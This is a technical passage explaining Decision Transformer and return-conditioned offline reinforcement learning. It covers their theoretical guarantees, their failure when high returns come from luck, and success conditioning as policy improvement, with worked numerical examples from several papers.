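Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced Decision Transformer, an offline method that doesn't estimate the value of any action. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on recorded episodes written as sequences of states, actions and *returns-to-go* (the total reward still to come). The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it. An operator then enters a high return-to-go, and the network predicts the actions that go with such a return.

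EDT looks for the action that would make a high reward most likely. Decision Transformer does the reverse, by assuming a high reward and predicting which action came before it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write the resulting policy for a target return *g* as

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

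The fraction is an importance weight that is larger for actions that led to the target more often. If the behaviour policy never takes an action, the new probability of that action is also zero. In the unseen-arm problem, conditioning on a reward of 1 therefore always selects the first arm.

The denominator can also be zero. If the log contains only choices of the $5 bill, no episode is worth $10, so conditioning on $10 gives 0/0 for both bills. The missing data therefore makes the conditional probability undefined, so the two problems coincide here.

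Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions. From every starting state, at least a share α of recorded episodes must reach the target return. At each step, the usual result must follow with probability at least 1 − ε. The target must also fall by the amount of each reward received. For episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's expected return then falls short of the target by at most

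$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

If ε is zero and the target is the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. The guarantee weakens quickly as α falls. With *H* = 10 and ε = 0.001, the limit on the shortfall is 1.2 out of a possible 10 when α = 0.1. When α = 0.01, the limit is 10.2, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

Long episodes can be a problem even in a deterministic world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which the method needs about 10^(*H*/2) episodes of *H* steps each to favour the better first action, because its data must include a whole episode with a high return. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. Methods that estimate values step by step need only examples of the individual steps.

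### When high returns come from luck

In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, one action always gives 0.99, and another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Only the second action ever gives a return of 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes it and earns 0.01 on average. A policy conditioned on 0.99 would take the first action instead, but in another of their examples no target return fixes the problem. The behaviour policy takes a good action 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. The good action gives 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad one with probability 0.1. Each action therefore produces a return of 1 in 9% of all episodes, so a policy conditioned on that return takes each half the time. It earns 0.5 on average, while always taking the good action would earn 0.9.

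More data wouldn't help in either case. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested for the problem in a gambling game with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1. One of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Return conditioning scored −0.02, while CQL, the pessimistic method described earlier, scored the maximum of 1. Return conditioning did better than CQL in one harder game, Connect Four (0.80 against 0.61), and worse in another, the puzzle game 2048 (0.57 against 0.70).

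To fix this, Paster and colleagues group episodes in a way that doesn't depend on luck, then condition on each group's average return. In the gambling game, for example, a group could contain every episode with the same action, including the losing ones. The method scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81 in the three games.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) offers a more favourable interpretation. Russo proves that, in tasks that end in either success or failure, exact conditioning on success never makes the policy worse. Conditioning also gives, to a first approximation, the largest improvement possible within a limit on the chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy, and the data determine that limit. In each state, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, with both weighted by how often the behaviour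 policy chooses each action.

In the example with the good and bad actions, the behaviour policy earned only 0.18, so conditioning on success improved it greatly even though the result was far from optimal. The gain can also be tiny, as in one of Russo's examples, where two arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the behaviour policy chooses each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain.

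If the behaviour policy always takes the same action, conditioning on success leaves the policy unchanged. In the case of the two bills, suppose a payoff of *x* dollars counts as success with probability *x*/10, so the five succeeds half the time and the ten always does. An agent that takes the ten with probability 0.001 would raise that probability to about 0.002. After ten rounds, with new data collected each time, it would take the ten about half the time. An agent that starts with zero probability of taking the ten would stay at zero. Russo notes that repeated conditioning includes no forced exploration and could therefore get stuck.

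The guarantee doesn't cover every definition of success. Developers often count an episode as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo simulated 100 arms. One reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the others gave widely varying rewards that averaged 0.5. Raising the threshold at first helped to pick out the reliable arm. Raising it too far favoured the volatile arms, which occasionally gave higher rewards, and made the policy worse than the original.

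### Returns that nobody has achieved

A target can also be missing because no single episode combined the best recorded actions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, explain that standard return conditioning can't do better than the best episode in the data. At every step, their method instead looks up the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, so it can follow one episode to a shared state and another from there. This is safe if outcomes are deterministic. But in the example with the 0.99 action, the highest recorded return is the lucky 1, so the method would choose the bad action.

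Selecting good episodes may account for much of Decision Transformer's success. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared it with a simple method that imitates only the best 10% of episodes. On nine D4RL datasets with all the reward moved to the final step, the simple method did better on seven and averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for Decision Transformer. The difference is small next to the variation between runs, but Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train. Imitating selected episodes doesn't help with an untried action either, since no episode contains one.

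*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that operators generally set the initial target return above the highest return that is theoretically possible. They are therefore conditioning on an event with probability zero. The network still produces an action because it extends whatever pattern it learned between returns and actions.

This can work well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a world model that takes a target return as an input, using nine D4RL tasks. Targets outside the range of the data generally gave better results than those inside it. Paster and colleagues point out that such simulated robot tasks are nearly deterministic, so a high return usually reflects good actions, and extending the pattern is reasonable. In the 5-and-10 log, every episode has the same action and return, so there is no pattern to extend. A network trained on it would almost certainly produce the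 five whatever target the operator entered.
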